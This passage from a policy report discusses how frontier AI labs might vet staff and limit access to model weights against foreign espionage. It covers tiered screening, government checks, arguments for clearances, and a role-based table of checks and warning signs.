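- For most employees, the lab would check immigration status and government lists of restricted people.
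- For people who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, it would also review "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The term comes from the arms-export rules. It covers regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
- For the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would adapt SEAD 4's whole-person assessment, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

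This is more proportionate than asking every employee for a Private SF-86, and it would let a lab admit a Chinese engineer on the basis of his conduct and contacts. The lab would still need export licences for jobs that involve controlled technology. Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to the one for partner countries, and the arms-export rules have a policy of denying them licences. Khawam and Schnabel expect labs would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, though not from the models in general.

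A technology control plan is also an incomplete defence against spies, because it is meant to keep controlled technology from foreign persons. A lab would have to extend the screening to Americans in the same roles.

SEAD 4 would also need changes before a company could use it. A lab that resolved every doubt against the applicant, as federal adjudicators do, could refuse nearly everyone with parents in China and then have to defend that policy in court. The lab would need evidence beyond a family tie, such as a hidden payment or an unexplained trip, before refusing someone. It could address any remaining doubt with closer monitoring or narrower access.

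### Lab vetting with a government check

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that a lab could do most of the vetting itself while federal agencies search their counterintelligence files and send back a recommendation. In the best case, this would combine facts from the lab and the agencies that might not be enough on their own. For example, the lab might notice that an engineer was opening files unrelated to his job, and an agency might know that his new friend worked for a foreign intelligence service.

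The main weakness is that the lab could not check the advice. A reply of "no concern" might mean that the agencies had looked carefully and found nothing, that they held no information about someone who had recently arrived from abroad, or that the FBI was watching the engineer and did not want to alert him. The agencies would at least need a way to tell the lab that they had too little information to advise.

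Labs may also hesitate to give the government influence over their staffing. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* recounts how Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. During such a dispute, a lab might suspect that a slow or negative recommendation had little to do with the engineer being vetted.

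The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) opened a possible route to this kind of vetting. It gives defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days from its signing on 5 June 2026 to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

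The agencies must therefore develop partnerships, but vetting is voluntary for both them and the companies. The memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies would check, which files they would search or how an employee could challenge the result. Agencies must act within existing law and budgets, so a lab could not use the memorandum to demand an FBI search.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether any partnership includes vetting. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, so a lack of announcements would prove little. Semafor reported that the White House has also declined to publish a separate framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

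### The case for defence-style rules

Some people think voluntary cooperation is far too weak. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories and argues that no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. He sees prosecutions such as Ding's as evidence that the government catches spies only after they get in.

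Arnold has written extensively about the harm that government secrecy can do, and he would leave low-risk models unregulated. But he would have the government treat the most dangerous models, and the methods of building them, as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and a clearance, and would have to take part in continuous security training and insider-threat programmes. A model's capacity to make decisions and plan strategically on its own would help determine whether these rules applied.

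Arnold makes a good case for compulsory security. As Nevo points out, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. But Arnold's comparisons give weaker support for requiring a clearance, because most people who work at nuclear power plants or with select agents do not need one, although the law requires other checks.

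Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he wants mandatory background checks and perhaps aerospace-style restrictions on hiring foreigners. The article gives no evidence for his estimate.

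Coxon's estimate is not absurd, however. If one in 1,000 employees were an agent of some country, a lab with 2,300 employees would have about a 90 percent chance of employing at least one. But the lab would still not know who the agent was, or whether a ban on foreign staff would remove him. Someone who accepted the estimate could just as reasonably conclude that far fewer people should have access to the weights.

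The two sides also disagree about what could make the United States lose its lead. Arnold fears that one successful theft could help China gain lasting military and economic superiority, which would justify losing some researchers to prevent it. Khawam and Schnabel think restrictions could lose the lead, because researchers would go elsewhere and China is actively recruiting them. No one has measured either risk well enough to settle the disagreement.

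### Reducing the number of people with access

A lab can reduce its exposure to spies by improving its vetting or by giving fewer people access. Suppose 1,200 people can reach the weights and one in every 1,000 is a foreign agent. The average number of agents with access after vetting is

expected agents = people with access × share who are agents × share of agents whom vetting misses.

Without vetting, this is 1,200 × 0.001, or 1.2. The table compares vetting that catches half of all agents with limiting access to 60 people.

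| People with access | Vetting | Expected agents | Chance of at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | None | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1,200 | Catches half | 0.6 | 45% |
| 60 | None | 0.06 | 6% |
| 60 | Catches half | 0.03 | 3% |

Limiting access to 60 people reduces the expected number of agents by 95 percent. Vetting alone would have to catch 95 percent of agents to do as well, and nobody has shown that any vetting system can. A smaller group is also easier to vet. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal employees, it will flag about 60 people in the original group but only three in the smaller one, few enough for investigators to examine each case thoroughly.

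These figures assume that the other 1,140 people cannot reach the weights. A programmer who can slip code into the protected system, or an administrator who can give himself permission, belongs among the 60, whatever his job title. The figures also assume that vetting works equally well on both groups, that the lab removes every agent it catches, and that each person is equally likely to be an agent.

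A foreign intelligence service would try to make the last assumption false. If only 60 posts offered access, it would have good reason to steer a planted applicant towards one of them or concentrate its recruiters on the people who held them. If the share of agents among the 60 rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the expected number of agents before vetting would return to 1.2, eliminating the benefit of the cut.

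If only a few custodians could reach the weights, an intelligence service would find it difficult to recruit one, because it would have fewer people to approach and the lab could watch each of them more closely. The lab could also keep the custodians' names private, rotate their duties and offer them help if someone threatened their families. Nevo suggests that people who could undermine a system's security alone may eventually need special protection.

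Cutting access to the weights would not protect what the other 1,140 people know about how the company trained its model. If a thief could no longer reach the weights, this knowledge might become the more attractive target.

### Checks for each role

The federal government grades its jobs by the damage that someone in them could do. OPM's *Position Designation System* (2017) describes three levels for jobs that affect national security: noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive and special-sensitive. A lab could likewise grade each role by what the person in it can actually reach. The table shows one way to do this, drawing on the designs above. All the checks would have to comply with employment law.

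| Role | Before access | During access |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with no route to weights or secret research | Identity, right to work, government lists, relevant convictions | Security training; new checks if the role changes |
| Product staff who hear confidential plans | The same, plus past jobs, degrees and outside work | Reporting of unusual approaches; limits on entering meeting rooms |
| Researchers who use unreleased models or know key training methods | The same, plus an interview and a review of substantive contacts | Logs of model use; need-to-know limits; regular rescreening |
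| Engineers who can change code, permissions or hardware around the weights | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, a credit report and references found by the lab; a government check if available | Two-person approval; notice of travel; close monitoring |
| Custodians who can copy, move or unlock weights | The same, plus a whole-person assessment by people outside the hiring team; a clearance if the law requires one | No solo access; intensive monitoring; yearly rescreening |
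| Visitors and contractors | Identity and purpose of visit | An escort, or the full checks for the role they perform |

Everyone in a role should answer the same questions, whatever their nationality. Employees still waiting for a decision should not have access to the weights.

The lab will rarely know whether it has missed an agent, but it can watch for signs that the scheme is failing:

- The number of people with access to the weights keeps rising, or temporary approvals become permanent.
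- Alerts arrive faster than investigators can review them, and staff start closing cases without speaking to anyone.
- Colleagues report nothing for months, or report mainly Chinese employees for ordinary phone calls and trips home.
- The people refused access nearly all share one ancestry, and the files contain little against them apart from where their relatives live.
- Hiring managers can overrule a refusal without writing down why.
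- Investigators fail to notice a false identity or a hidden second job that the lab has planted as a test.
- A custodian approves a test request that has no legitimate purpose. Nevo recommends quarterly government exercises in which testers use an insider's credentials, and these could also show whether anyone notices what a rogue employee does after logging in.
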